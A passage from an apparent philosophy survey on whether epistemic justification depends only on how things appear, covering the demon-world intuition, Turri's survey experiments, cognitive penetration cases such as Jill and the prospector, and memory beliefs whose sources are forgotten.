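An externalist might not be troubled by this, because Norma's only failing is that she is less confident than her evidence supports. Silins answers that her caution doesn't seem to be a failing. If our evidence includes everything we know, most of us are less confident than we should be about most ordinary things, and nobody would have thought so before hearing the theory. Silins assumes that confidence should match probability exactly, which is open to question, but he thinks he needs only the weaker assumption that someone whose evidence guarantees a proposition should be more confident of it than someone whose evidence doesn't.

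The third row can also describe one person. Suppose Susan is 90 per cent confident of each animal, and that the probability of the dog on her evidence is 0.9. On the theory that evidence is knowledge, her confidence in the dog is exactly right, but her confidence in the unicorn is too low, because she has better evidence for it. To correct this, she would have to raise her confidence in only one of the animals, but she has no way to tell which.

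Silins also considers an objection from self-knowledge. Suppose Norma sees that a dial reads 0.4. If that fact is part of her evidence, and she can know by reflection what her evidence is, she could reason that her evidence includes this fact, that evidence must be true, and that the dial therefore reads 0.4. Reaching this conclusion by reflection may be harmless, since she already knew it by looking. But knowing that there is a dial in the room arguably requires that there are no fake dials nearby, and then she could learn by reflection that there are none, which she didn't know before. Silins treats this as a puzzle rather than a refutation, because similar puzzles arise for the popular view that the content of our thoughts depends on our environment.

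### Does parity lead to internalism?

Littlejohn (2009) argues in *The Externalist's Demon* that *Parity* doesn't establish internalism. Parity is the principle that Vicki is justified in believing whatever Norma is justified in believing. Under this principle, Vicki has enough justification whenever Norma does, but Norma may still have additional reasons that Vicki lacks. To rule this out, an internalist needs a second principle, *Equality*, on which exactly the same facts are relevant to the justification of both.

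Littlejohn objects that anyone who accepts Equality must say that nobody knows anything about the outside world, that falsehoods can be evidence, or that a person can know something without its being part of her evidence. Huemer would presumably choose the last of these, since he thinks that only appearances affect justification. Littlejohn finds it odd to say that a woman knows she has hands but that this is no reason for her to believe she isn't handless. A phenomenal conservative can reply that her justified belief that she has hands is such a reason, and that her deceived duplicate has the same one.

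If the intuition about Vicki is only that she is justified too, Littlejohn is right that an externalist can accept it. But Lehrer and Cohen claimed that we would be "just as well justified" in the demon's world, and Silins defends a principle on which duplicates are justified to the same *degree*. If they are right, Norma can't have extra reasons that make her more justified than Vicki. The externalist could say that Norma's extra reasons make no difference to how justified she is, but then, as Silins remarks, they would be idle.

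Huemer's argument needs a case in which the external factor makes the difference between having enough justification and not. An externalist can therefore avoid his original speech by holding that appearances always provide enough justification and that outside facts only add to it. This externalist can tell Susan to believe in both animals, and she would face only the milder speech about confidence.

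Littlejohn also describes intuitions that favour externalism. Norma might think, "If I have no more reason to believe I have hands than a deceived person does, I shouldn't believe it." This will sound right to many people, but it isn't a good general rule. Suppose a doctor uses an excellent test on two patients, both results are positive, and she later learns that the first was a false alarm. Her reason for the second diagnosis is no better than her reason for the first was, but she should still accept the second. Norma's thought may be attractive because a demon's victim is wrong about almost everything, so comparing herself with one makes her wonder whether she is a victim too.

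### What people outside philosophy say

Philosophers often treat the judgement about Vicki as obvious. In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*, Turri reports three online experiments with people in the United States and concludes that most people reject this judgement.

The first experiment had 961 participants, of whom 919 passed a comprehension check. Some read about Maria, who owns more than ten thousand watches and checks an extremely accurate inventory to see whether she has a certain Rolex. The inventory lists one. Half of these readers learned that she does own it, and half that she doesn't. Others read about a camper who hears two bangs in deer-hunting season, which either were or weren't gunshots. Participants then said what the person *should* believe, or what it was rational, reasonable or responsible to believe, or what the person was justified in believing, or what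 the evidence justified. They answered on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). The average was 1.95 when the belief was true and 0.39 when it was false, and the choice of word made no difference. When the belief was true, 72 per cent of participants recommended believing it outright, and when it was false, 28 per cent did.

The second experiment was about Victor, to whom it seems that he is looking at a fox. In one version he is on his patio and there is a fox. In another he is on the patio and there isn't. In the third he is a brain in a vat. Of 210 participants, 165 passed the comprehension questions, and they answered as follows:

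| | Should believe it | Has good evidence | Knows it | Could be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the patio, real fox | 91% | 79% | 68% | 22% |
| On the patio, no fox | 24% | 29% | 13% | 16% |
| Brain in a vat | 39% | 28% | 21% | 19% |

Turri's text gives 10 per cent for the first figure in the second row, but his statistical tests fit 11 people out of 45, which is 24 per cent. The differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in blame.

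In the third experiment, 91 people read about a man who sees a fox and a brain in a vat that seems to see one. They then said which had better evidence. Seventy-two chose the man, 18 said the evidence was equally good, and one chose the brain.

These results count against the claim that everybody finds Vicki as justified as Norma, but they give reliabilists little support. A man on his patio presumably has reliable eyesight even when there is no fox, yet participants rated his evidence no higher than the brain's. They seem to have cared about whether the belief was true, whereas reliabilists, like most internalists, think that a false belief can be fully justified. The results fit better with the view that only knowledge justifies belief.

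The questions may also have encouraged people to answer from their own point of view. Participants knew whether there was a fox, and someone who knows there isn't may say Victor shouldn't believe there is one, simply because the belief is false. The options in the second experiment were that Victor "has good evidence" or "only thinks he has good evidence", and the second is a natural thing to say about anyone who has been fooled. More than a fifth of those who read about the real fox said Victor could properly be blamed for thinking he saw it, which suggests some found the question puzzling. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a related paper on assertion, found that taking another person's perspective affects judgements about justification. The disagreement between philosophers and Turri's participants may therefore be partly about whose perspective to take, and it is hard to take Victor's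 after reading that there is no fox.

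## Does it matter what caused an appearance?

Something outside Vicki deceives her. A person's own fears, wishes and unfounded beliefs might also change how things look to her, and some philosophers who think Vicki is justified deny that the person is justified in these cases. They think the cause of an appearance can weaken its power to justify a belief. If they are right, two appearances can be alike to the subject and yet justify different things, and Appearance Internalism is false.

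### Jill and the prospector

The best-known case comes from Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she next sees him, his expression is neutral, but her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes this as further evidence that he is angry. She doesn't know that her belief has affected what she sees. Phenomenal conservatism implies that the look of Jack's face gives her some justification for the belief.

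Siegel compares this to a gossip circle. Suppose Jill tells Jack a rumour, and he forgets who told him and repeats it to her. It would be silly for her to treat his report as much confirmation. Similarly, Jill thinks she is checking her belief against Jack's face, but she is checking it against an appearance that the belief itself produced.

Markie (2005), in *The Mystery of Direct Perceptual Justification*, gives a similar case about desire. Two prospectors look at a gold nugget in a pan. It looks like gold to one because she has learned to recognise gold by sight, and to the other, a novice, because he wants to find gold. Markie denies that wishful thinking can give the novice's belief the kind of justification that the expert's skill gives hers.

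It is unclear how often beliefs and desires change what people see rather than what they conclude from it. Siegel, in *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, describes an experiment by Keith Payne in which White Americans pressed a key to say whether they had seen a tool or a gun. They mistook pliers for a gun more often after seeing pictures of Black men than of White men. In an unpublished follow-up, Payne asked participants how they had reached each answer. Those who said they had seen the object made no mistakes, and those who made the stereotyped mistakes mostly said that they just knew what it was. This suggests that the pictures affected their judgements and not how the pliers looked. Still, an imaginary case is enough to refute phenomenal conservatism, because Huemer holds that the view is true in every possible world.

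### Can a belief produce its own evidence?

The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. Jill's belief that Jack is angry is unjustified before she sees him.
2. The belief makes his face look angry to her, and she has no defeater.
3. If phenomenal conservatism is true, she now has some justification for the belief.
4. But a belief can't gain justification by way of an experience that it caused.
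5. So phenomenal conservatism is false.

The fourth step is too strong as it stands. A man may open the fridge because he believes there is mustard in it, and then see the mustard. His belief caused his experience, but only by affecting where he looked. Siegel therefore sets aside influences that only direct a person's eyes or attention, and considers those that change how things look to someone attending to the same objects. Some of these are harmless too. An X-ray may look different to a radiologist because of what she knows, and she learns more from it. So the objector has to say which causes are bad.

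A phenomenal conservative might instead reject the second step and look for a defeater, which real wishful thinkers often have. According to the psychologist Ziva Kunda, people who favour a conclusion tend not to search their memories very hard for evidence against it, so they may have counterevidence they haven't brought to mind. Tucker also points out in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* that an ordinary novice would know that he can't tell gold from fool's gold.

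Jill doesn't have a defeater just because her experience matches what she already believed. A rule requiring us to double-check every such experience would undermine ordinary perception. Anyone entering a classroom expects to see chairs, and doesn't need to check again when she sees them. A more plausible rule would require double-checking only when a person could notice her belief's influence on her experience, but Jill can't notice it. In one of Siegel's versions of the case, she has even forgotten her suspicion by the time she sees Jack.

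### Appearances that work like conclusions

In the later paper, Siegel distinguishes irrational causes from causes that have nothing to do with reason. A frightened woman suspects, with no evidence, that there is a gun in her fridge. When she looks inside, her suspicion makes her seem to see one. Someone who has taken a drug might have the same experience. Siegel argues that the frightened woman's experience gives her less support than usual for believing there is a gun, because it comes from an irrational process, whether or not she is aware of this. Siegel takes no position on whether an experience caused by the drug also gives less support.

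McGrath (2013), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, explains how an appearance could inherit bad grounds. Suppose the pebble looks yellowish to the novice, and his wish causes him to move from this appearance to that of a gold nugget. If he had moved in the same way from the *belief* that the pebble was yellowish to the *belief* that it was gold, he would have been jumping to a conclusion. McGrath calls a step between appearances *quasi-inferential* if the corresponding step between beliefs would be an inference by the person. An inference can pass on justification but can't create it, and McGrath thinks the same is true of these steps. An appearance that results from such a step can justify a belief only if the earlier appearance justifies its own content and gives the later one enough support.

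McGrath calls all other appearances *receptive*. He thinks they provide justification directly, and he recommends that phenomenal conservatives restrict their principle to them. His examples include these:

| Appearance | Where it comes from | Does it justify belief? |
|---|---|---|
| One tree looks farther away than another | Depth cues that the visual system processes | Yes, directly |
| The sky looks like a sunset | Its colours, and the knowledge that it is evening | Yes, through a good quasi-inference |
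| A bird looks like a pine warbler | Its general look, and a birdwatcher's training | Yes, through a good quasi-inference |
| A pebble looks like a gold nugget | Its yellowish look, and a wish | No |

The case of the trees shows why McGrath counts only steps that the *person* takes. The viewer's visual system may process depth cues badly, but she isn't the one jumping to a conclusion. We don't usually think people are unreasonable to trust their eyes when they are fooled by an optical illusion they have never heard of.

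Appearances that a person causes deliberately are a harder case. McGrath imagines making things look like gold to himself by an act of will and then forgetting that he did so. Because the appearance comes from a plan rather than a quasi-inference, his proposal implies that he is justified in believing that he sees gold. To avoid this, he could count the plan as another kind of bad reasoning. But he also imagines someone who takes a pill that makes her a brain in a vat and then forgets taking it. Her beliefs seem to him as reasonable as those of any other brain in a vat. He leaves the question open.

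The proposal also leads to an Absurd Speech. Suppose two pebbles look exactly alike to a prospector who has no defeaters. Both look yellowish and clearly gold, but one looks like gold because of a quirk in his visual system and the other because of his wish. On McGrath's view, he may believe that the first is gold but not that the second is. The only difference is whether the appearance of gold depends on another appearance, and he may be unable to detect it.

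*Appearances, Rationality, and Justified Belief* suggests a way to explain what is wrong with this speech. An "unsound" appearance can rationally require a belief without justifying it. McGrath similarly says that the novice's belief may be reasonable *given* how the pebble looks to him, although he ought not to have that appearance. On this view, the prospector would be irrational to treat the pebbles differently, but only one of his beliefs would be justified. This reply rejects Huemer's inference from what is justified to what a person may rationally believe.

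### The false diary entry

In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer accepts that beliefs like Jill's are justified. He imagines that you write in your diary that you petted a black cat today, which is false. Ten years later, having forgotten what happened, you read the entry and believe it. Your belief is justified. Now suppose you wrote the entry because you had irrationally taken a dog you were petting for a cat. Huemer thinks this makes no difference to what you should believe when you read the entry, because your evidence is the same. In his view, Jill has likewise given herself misleading evidence, but it is still evidence.

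The example shows that evidence can have an irrational source and still justify a belief. But anyone who read the diary would draw the same conclusion, whereas nobody else would see anger in Jack's face. The diarist made her mistake before she wrote the entry and now interprets it correctly, while Jill's mistake affects how she interprets Jack's face.

Siegel's gossip circle is also an imperfect comparison. Jill presumably remembers telling Jack the rumour, which gives her a reason to discount it when he repeats it to her. If she had forgotten, and had no reason to suspect that it came from her, she would be as entitled to believe him as anyone else he told would be.

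Tucker has a different explanation of why we think badly of the novice. As McGrath reports it, Tucker holds that the novice's belief is justified, but the novice isn't in a position to know that the pebble is gold and is to blame if he gets it wrong. Markie replied with a case of two brains in vats that seem to see gold, one because of something like an expert's training and the other because of a wish. Neither can know anything about gold or form reliable beliefs about it, but the wishful brain still seems worse off. Tucker answers that only the wishful brain is blameworthy.

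Many externalists say that Vicki is blameless but unjustified, and Tucker says that the wishful brain is justified but blameworthy. But blame doesn't fit every case, since the wishful brain may have tried hard to be objective. McGrath suggests that a conservative could instead appeal to bad cognitive functioning, which need not be anyone's fault.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Skene thinks the objectors may be confusing an evaluation of the person with an evaluation of the belief. On this view, Jill is irrational even though her belief is rational. Bach and Engel used the same distinction to defend externalism. Skene's explanation works best if Jill is generally suspicious of people. Siegel and McGrath can reply that they are judging a single step, from what Jack's face shows to how it looks to Jill, not her character.

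### The walnut tree

In another of Markie's examples, a brain malfunction makes it seem to someone looking at a walnut tree that the tree was planted on April 24, 1914. No sign gives the date. If he has no reason to doubt the appearance, phenomenal conservatism implies that he has some justification for believing that the tree was planted then. McGrath's restriction doesn't seem to help here, because a malfunction is not a quasi-inference. A phenomenal conservative could avoid this result by restricting the principle to perceptual appearances and denying that this is one.

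Huemer replies in his encyclopedia entry that anyone with ordinary background knowledge has a defeater, since people can't normally tell when a tree was planted by looking at it. This also explains why such a person could accept that the tree is tall but doubt the date without sounding absurd. Huemer says that if we imagine someone who lacks this knowledge, the case becomes so strange that we can hardly picture the experience. Our reaction may then come from the ordinary case, in which the belief would be unjustified. He gives the same reply about people to whom abhorrent moral claims seem true.

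The warning about strange cases is reasonable, but it also applies to Susan and her unicorn. Huemer can say that her case is less vulnerable because his argument depends on what she says about her own attitudes, and we can see what is wrong with her speech without knowing what clairvoyance is like. The walnut tree case has no similar argument to support it, so we have to judge directly whether the appearance justifies the belief.

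### Keeping Jill's ignorance in view

Some of our reaction to Jill may also come from facts she doesn't know. We know that Jack's expression is neutral, and we know why it looks angry to her. In the original story, she also held the belief before she saw him, so it may still rest partly on her earlier, bad grounds, even if seeing his face has given her better ones. We can remove this complication by supposing that she has forgotten her suspicion.

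Suppose Jill goes to a party and sees Jack and a stranger called Colin. Colin is scowling. Jack isn't, but her forgotten suspicion still affects how he looks to her, so the two men look equally angry. If only her belief about Colin is justified, she could give the Absurd Speech again, saying that both faces seem equally angry and that she has noticed no reason to distrust her eyes about either, but that she believes only Colin is angry. If she asked herself what to think about Jack, it's hard to see what she could reasonably do except believe that he is angry.

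Philosophers' reactions to such cases vary. Siegel, in *Weakening the power of experience*, grants that it can seem plausible that Jill has as much reason to believe her eyes as she would without the fear, and also plausible that she doesn't. Tucker, who defends phenomenal conservatism about perception, admits that he sometimes has the intuition that the wishful prospector isn't justified. He adds that many others don't, and see nothing odd in calling the prospector justified once the story clearly rules out defeaters.

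Even if we keep Jill's ignorance in mind, the look of Jack's face still seems to give her no information about his mood, because it would have looked angry to her whatever his mood was. That is a good reason for us not to rely on her report, but it gives her a reason to doubt her eyes only if she has some inkling of it. So the intuition against Jill seems to hold up as a judgement about how she got her evidence, but much less clearly as a judgement about what she should now believe.

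Phenomenal conservatives must still accept some uncomfortable results. An unfounded suspicion can support itself, as long as the person doesn't realise what is happening. If prejudice did make a pair of pliers look like a gun to someone, and he had no reason to distrust himself, he would have some justification for believing it was a gun.

Their critics must accept that Jill can be justified in trusting the appearance of only one of two faces that look equally angry to her, though she can't tell which, or else say that justification and rationality can differ. These critics don't have to give up internalism altogether. Jill's suspicion is in her own mind, so an internalist who bases justification on a person's mental states, including how those states cause one another, can agree with Siegel. Siegel says her conclusion is compatible with several kinds of internalism.

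Some reliabilists, including Jack Lyons, instead explain the problem by saying that fear and desire are unreliable guides to what is there. But Tucker argues that these cases are an even worse problem for reliabilists than for phenomenal conservatives. One difficulty is that in a stream where almost every yellowish pebble was gold, the novice's wish would lead him to true beliefs nearly every time, so a simple reliabilist would have to call those beliefs justified.

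## Does it matter how a belief was formed once the evidence is forgotten?

Jill forgot the suspicion that made Jack's face look angry to her, but she could still see his face. Many ordinary beliefs have no such support. Most people can't say how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, yet they seem justified in believing it.

### Sally and the broccoli

Goldman used beliefs whose evidence has been forgotten to object to internalism in a 1999 paper that Feldman and Conee quote. In his example, Sally read last year in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no other evidence either way. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. In a second version, Sally's present state of mind is the same, but she got the belief from the *National Inquirer*, a tabloid he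 assumes to be unreliable. He thinks this belief is unjustified, because the way she acquired it still matters.

Reliabilism can explain both verdicts. Frise (2017) reports in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* that many reliabilists think memory is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that if the beliefs that go into it are true, most of those that come out are too. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 of the newspaper's health claims are true and 40 in 100 of the tabloid's, and that memory turns 2 in 100 of the true ones into false ones. About 88 in 100 of the beliefs Sally remembers from the newspaper will then be true, and about 39 in 100 of those from the tabloid. Her memory works equally well in both cases, but it doesn't correct the false beliefs she got from the tabloid.

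Internalists face an awkward choice. If the two Sallys differ in justification, the difference comes from something in the past that Sally can no longer detect, which looks like an external factor. If they don't differ, the second Sally's belief was unjustified when she put down the tabloid and became justified after she forgot what she had read.

In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci compares the second option to money laundering. His example is Joe, a coffee addict who knowingly talked himself into believing that coffee is healthy because he wanted it to be, and has since forgotten doing so. But Dogramaci thinks it is no better to call Joe's belief irrational, because that leaves Joe in a "rut". Joe has no evidence against the belief and no reason to suspect its origin, so he must either keep an irrational belief or change his mind for no reason. New evidence may not free him either, because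 if he started out too confident that coffee is healthy, he will probably remain a little too confident after taking in evidence that it isn't.

The disagreement here is not between internalists and externalists. Dogramaci lists Goldman and Huemer among those who think that a belief like Joe's stays irrational, and Feldman and Conee among those who think it becomes rational. He sides with Feldman and Conee. People criticise one another's irrational beliefs to make testimony more trustworthy, he argues, and criticising Joe for a mistake he has completely forgotten does no good. This seems too quick, since a friend who remembers how Joe formed his belief could usefully warn other people not to rely on it.

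### What Sally still has

Feldman and Conee argue that both Sallys have evidence now, though not the evidence they started with. Part of it may be the recollection itself, which can be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence. In their example, Hilary has only recently become a brain in a vat and believes that he ate oatmeal yesterday. If the memory is faint, and he can't think why he would have eaten something he finds distasteful, he isn't well justified. If it seems like an ordinary, vivid memory of his usual breakfast, he is. The memory is false and artificial in both cases, so only how it seems to Hilary can make the difference.

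A normal adult also has background evidence. Sally has heard many times that vegetables are healthy, and she knows that she is generally right about this sort of thing. Feldman and Conee doubt that her belief would be justified if she had neither background information nor any reason to trust her memory.

Conee and Feldman argue that Sally's memory already supported her belief that broccoli is healthy, but her knowledge that it came from a tabloid was a defeater. Forgetting the source removed the defeater and did not supply the justification. They compare her with a Sally who remembers where she read the claim and believes it anyway, and who is plainly less reasonable. They agree with Goldman that the forgetful Sally doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, but they treat this as a Gettier case, like Smith's true and justified belief about the Ford.

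Frise makes a similar point about how well we recall things. He compares two men with the same past, one of whom recalls a fact immediately and vividly while the other recalls it dimly. Psychologists have found that people are more confident of what comes to mind easily, and Frise thinks this confidence must be roughly rational, or else we would be systematically irrational about what we remember. He concludes that the second man is less justified, and so doubts that memory simply preserves whatever justification a belief had at the start.

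Critics object to both kinds of evidence. Dogramaci points out that Sally can't support her trust in memory without relying on memory, because she has to remember any evidence that her past beliefs were mostly right. Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports Fabrice Teroni's objection that the recollection explains why a person is inclined to judge that something is true, but not why the judgement is justified. Thomas Senor adds that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief worse, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't make it better. Feldman and Conee can answer Senor that they treat the two cases alike, since the Sally who read the newspaper has also lost her original evidence and now relies on the same substitute as the other Sally.

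Feldman and Conee's last argument, published in 2001, anticipates Huemer's 2006 argument from Susan's Absurd Speech. Suppose the same Sally believes that broccoli is healthy, which she got from the tabloid, and that peas are healthy, which she got from the newspaper. She has forgotten both sources, but reasonably thinks that she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy ones. Feldman and Conee say that it would be "completely unreasonable" for her to give up only one of the two beliefs. An externalist can answer, as before, that this is a point about rationality and that the broccoli belief may still be unjustified.

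### Can past evidence still count?

An internalist could instead accept that the past matters to justification but deny that something is external just because it is past. Frise distinguishes *time-slice* theories, on which a person's justification at a moment depends directly only on how things are at that moment, from *historical* theories, on which the past can also matter directly. Either kind can be internalist. A historical theory can count what Sally thought when she read the tabloid, since that was as much a part of her mental life as what she thinks today.

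Evidentialists, who hold that justification depends entirely on evidence, usually take the time-slice view. But *Evidentialism as an Historical Theory* (Fantl 2020) treats evidentialism as a theory that can also count past evidence. Sally's belief about peas could then be supported by an article she has forgotten, while her belief about broccoli would be supported only by the tabloid.

The view that a belief's history matters is attractive in cases of long reasoning. Frise reports an example from Kelly in which two people work through the same argument, but one makes a serious error along the way. By the end they are in exactly the same mental state. It seems wrong to say they are equally justified in their conclusion, but a time-slice theory implies that they are.

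The same person can do both pieces of reasoning. Suppose a treasurer adds up the accounts of two clubs on Monday and makes a mistake in one of them. On Tuesday she remembers both totals equally well, and nothing suggests a mistake in either. If only the correct sum justifies belief, she could say that both totals seem equally trustworthy but that she accepts only one, for no apparent reason. A historical internalist may object that things did not always seem alike to her, since she went through different steps on Monday. That is true, but she has to decide what to believe on Tuesday, when she can't use that difference.

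Discoveries about forgotten sources raise a similar problem. Frise imagines a woman who learned a fact from a history textbook, forgot where she learned it, and now discovers that the book is mostly wrong. Suppose the woman, Sally, also learned a fact from a reliable book and has forgotten that source too. If the discovery defeats her justification for the first fact, she loses that justification with no idea which of her beliefs is affected. Frise notes that people remember their sources so badly that they would often lose justification this way without noticing. But if the discovery makes no difference, Sally can justifiably keep the belief she got from the textbook, although she could not justifiably form a new one on the same grounds. Frise finds this asymmetry troubling too.

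### Acquiring a belief and keeping it

Lasonen-Aarnio used memory to argue against phenomenal conservatism in the 2024 debate. As Huemer reports her objection in *Evidence Is Seemings*, people can be justified in believing something just because they remember it, even if they have forgotten how they learned it. On her view, the belief is justified because it results from the normal operation of memory, and no appearance is needed.

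Huemer replies that a person needs evidence only to acquire a belief. She may keep it without evidence as long as she has no defeaters and her memory is working normally.

The distinction is plausible, since nobody could spend every morning looking for fresh evidence for everything she believed the night before. But in the same piece Huemer also claims that appearances are the *only* things that affect whether beliefs are justified. The normal working of memory isn't an appearance, and it can fail without anything seeming different.

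Suppose Sally learned that Anna's birthday is on 3 May and Ben's is on 6 June. A small fault in her brain has since changed her memory of Ben's birthday to 9 June. Both dates now seem equally right to her. Huemer's rule allows her to keep her belief about Anna, but it doesn't cover her belief about Ben, because her memory hasn't worked normally. If nothing else justified that belief, Sally could say that both dates seem equally right, that she has no reason to trust her memory more about one than the other, and that she believes only the date for Anna, for no apparent reason.

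Huemer can reply that something else does justify it, since he counts memory experiences as appearances. If Ben's birthday seems to Sally to be on 9 June, phenomenal conservatism gives her some justification for believing that it is, whether or not her memory is working normally. She may then believe both dates, and she has no reason to make the speech.

This reply works for beliefs that seem true when the person considers them. But the normal working of memory then makes no difference to whether they are justified, and the rule about keeping beliefs matters only for beliefs that don't seem true in this way, which are the ones Lasonen-Aarnio's objection is about. Suppose Sally merely finds that she believes both dates, with no sense of remembering either or of being right. If the state of her memory decides which belief is justified in this case, she can give the speech after all. If it doesn't,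 either both beliefs are justified without seeming true, which concedes Lasonen-Aarnio's point, or neither is, and many beliefs with forgotten sources may be unjustified.

Perhaps Huemer only meant to describe how people usually come to keep their beliefs. His rule would then be that anyone may keep any belief that nothing counts against. Frise calls a view of this sort *epistemic conservatism*, and McGrath defends it by arguing that beliefs in memory are innocent until proven guilty. Sally would have no Absurd Speech to give, because she can tell which beliefs she already holds. But Joe could keep his belief about coffee once he had forgotten his wishful thinking. And merely holding a belief would help to justify it, so appearances would not be the only thing that mattered.

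The rule also relies on a sharp distinction between keeping a belief and acquiring one. Frise notes that, on the prevailing view, remembering an event normally involves constructing new content, not just retrieving a record. If memory for facts works similarly, Sally's memory might have changed 6 June to 9 June while working normally, and she would be "keeping" a belief she had never acquired.

### Huemer's earlier theory

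Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, held that the justification of a remembered belief is the product of the person's justification for adopting it and the justification for *retaining* it that seeming to remember provides. He rejected three other accounts, on which the justification comes from a belief that memory is reliable, a memory experience supplies a new, foundational justification, or memory merely preserves the belief's original justification. The table of contents of Huemer (2022), *Understanding Knowledge*, lists four corresponding theories of memory, the last of which is the "Dualistic Theory".

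Both parts of the 1999 theory conflict with his later views. In 1999 he held that seeming memories justify a person in keeping a belief, but in 2024 he holds that keeping one requires no evidence. The 1999 requirement that a belief be justified when first formed also conflicts with phenomenal conservatism. If Sally seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, and nothing counts against it, phenomenal conservatism implies that she has some justification for believing it, even if she first got the belief from a tabloid.

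The accounts also differ about a person with no past. Frise describes a man who has just popped into existence as the exact mental twin of someone with ordinary memories, so that his own apparent memories are all misleading. The verdicts on whether each belief is justified are roughly these, assuming that each person seems to remember the fact and has no defeaters:

| | Good source, forgotten | Bad source, forgotten | No past at all |
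|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only preserves justification | Yes | No | No |
| Feldman and Conee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huemer's 1999 theory | Yes | No | Yes, once he adopts the belief |
| Phenomenal conservatism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Huemer's 1999 theory, someone who believed a tabloid last year is less justified than someone whose memories are entirely fictitious. Huemer could defend this by saying that only the first person has done something wrong. But one person could have a belief of each kind, as in the cases Bergmann used against him, and be unable to tell which was which.

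Huemer's more recent remarks point towards the verdicts in the last row. He accepts that Jill may trust how Jack's face looks to her, even though her own irrational suspicion caused it to look that way. Joe's irrational belief about coffee may well be why coffee now seems healthy to him. If so, Joe is now justified, and Huemer has to give up his earlier view that such a belief stays irrational. The argument from indiscernible beliefs gives him a reason to do so, since he can hardly use the Absurd Speech against reliabilists while holding a theory of memory that permits it.

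### Beliefs that are not in mind

A person is usually not thinking about a given belief, even if she could easily recall her evidence for it. Goldman argues that at any given moment she is thinking of almost nothing she knows, so no conscious experience, memory or premise is available to justify most of her beliefs.

Feldman and Conee offer two replies. The first is that, strictly speaking, only conscious evidence justifies beliefs, but a belief the person isn't thinking about can be justified in a secondary sense because they have reasons for it in memory. The second is that memories can be evidence even when nobody is thinking of them. Goldman had objected to an earlier proposal of theirs with the example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to have experiences from which he would learn about the landscape, yet he isn't justified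 in any beliefs about it. Feldman and Conee answer that a person with a memory already has evidence, while the passenger could acquire it by opening his eyes.

In later work they suggested that a disposition to recall something *as known* can justify a belief that isn't in mind. But dispositions can fail at a particular moment. Frise describes a man who tries to recall a fact he learned long ago but momentarily can't, and doesn't even feel that he knows it. If his justification depends on how things seem to him while he is trying, he has none, although he may have been justified a moment earlier, when he wasn't thinking about it. Frise has also argued that, on a leading theory of what beliefs are, people have no stored beliefs, so there would be no justification of stored beliefs to explain.

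The problem is harder for Appearance Internalism. Imagine two women in dreamless sleep, a chemist and one who has never studied chemistry. Nothing seems true to either of them. If justification depended only on how things seem at the time, the chemist would be no better justified in her beliefs about acids than the other woman. Huemer could say that the chemist is merely keeping her beliefs and needs no evidence for that, but he would then be relying on the normal working of memory again. He could instead count how things *would* seem to her if she thought about acids. This fits the spirit of his view, but it allows two people to differ in justification when their actual appearances are the same.

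Neither amendment leads to an Absurd Speech, because a sleeper can't compare her beliefs, and once she wakes and considers them, they seem some way to her. For the same reason, Huemer's argument doesn't rule out an external factor that affects only beliefs nobody is considering.

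## What can outside factors explain that appearances cannot?

Huemer's argument shows how awkward an outside factor can be for a person who can't detect it. Externalists think such factors matter anyway, because justification is supposed to lead people to the truth. Superstitions and wishes can feel as convincing as good eyesight, but they seldom do this.

### Justification and truth

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute expect justification to make a belief likelier to be true. Alston, who called his view an "internalist externalism", held that a justified belief must rest on an adequate ground, which must make the belief likely to be true. Sosa explains justification by intellectual virtues, abilities such as good eyesight that mostly lead a person to truths in suitable conditions. Even BonJour, one of externalism's best-known critics, wrote in his 1985 book that justification would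 have little value if justified beliefs were no likelier than others to be true.

How things seem to someone doesn't guarantee that their beliefs are likely to be true. Suppose that only 20 in every 100 things Walter seems to remember actually happened, and that he has never had reason to notice. Phenomenal conservatism implies that he has some justification for believing each of the 100. Huemer accepts results of this kind. He writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that phenomenal conservatives don't think appearances are guaranteed to be even generally reliable, only that it is rational to trust them by default until grounds for doubt turn up.

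Huemer does offer another connection between appearances and truth, based on Richard Foley's account of rationality. Foley thinks, roughly, that it is rational to do something if, from your own point of view, it would seem a reasonably effective way of achieving your goals. Suppose your goal is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. If it seems to you that there is a squirrel outside, and you have no grounds for doubt, believing that there is one will seem a good way of achieving that goal. Huemer thinks Foley's account supports this conclusion about appearances, though Foley doesn't draw it.

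On this view, a justified belief is a sensible attempt at the truth, whether or not such attempts usually succeed. We may not be able to ask more of Walter than that, but the view doesn't explain why his justified beliefs about the past are worth having when four-fifths of them are false.

### Do we need a reason to trust appearances?

BonJour wanted justified beliefs to be likely to be true, and he wanted the believer to have a reason to think they are. He calls such a reason a *metajustification*, because it justifies the thought that one's justification is good. In 2004 he objected to phenomenal conservatism on this ground. If Walter has no reason to think his memory is reliable, BonJour argued, he would have to regard it as an accident if his memory led him to the truth.

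Huemer replies that the demand leads to scepticism. Suppose it seems to you that there is a squirrel outside, and someone asks why you think your eyes are reliable. You say that you have often checked them by touch. By the same standard, you now need a reason to think these checks are a good sign of reliable eyesight, then a reason to trust that reason, and so on without end. The demand also seems to apply to every theory of justification, since whatever a theory says justifies a belief, we can ask why we should think it is a sign of truth.

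In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer says that the demand to vouch for appearances is either easy to meet or unfair. Presumably it is easy if you may use some appearances to check others, for example by comparing your memories with old photographs. It is unfair if you may not rely on any appearances, because nobody could defend perception, memory or reasoning that way.

Externalists can keep the link between justification and truth and avoid the regress. The regress starts only because BonJour requires the believer to have a *reason* to think that her eyes are reliable. If their reliability is enough, she needs no further belief about them. Alston, for example, requires that a person be able to become aware of the ground of her belief, but not that she be able to tell that the ground is adequate.

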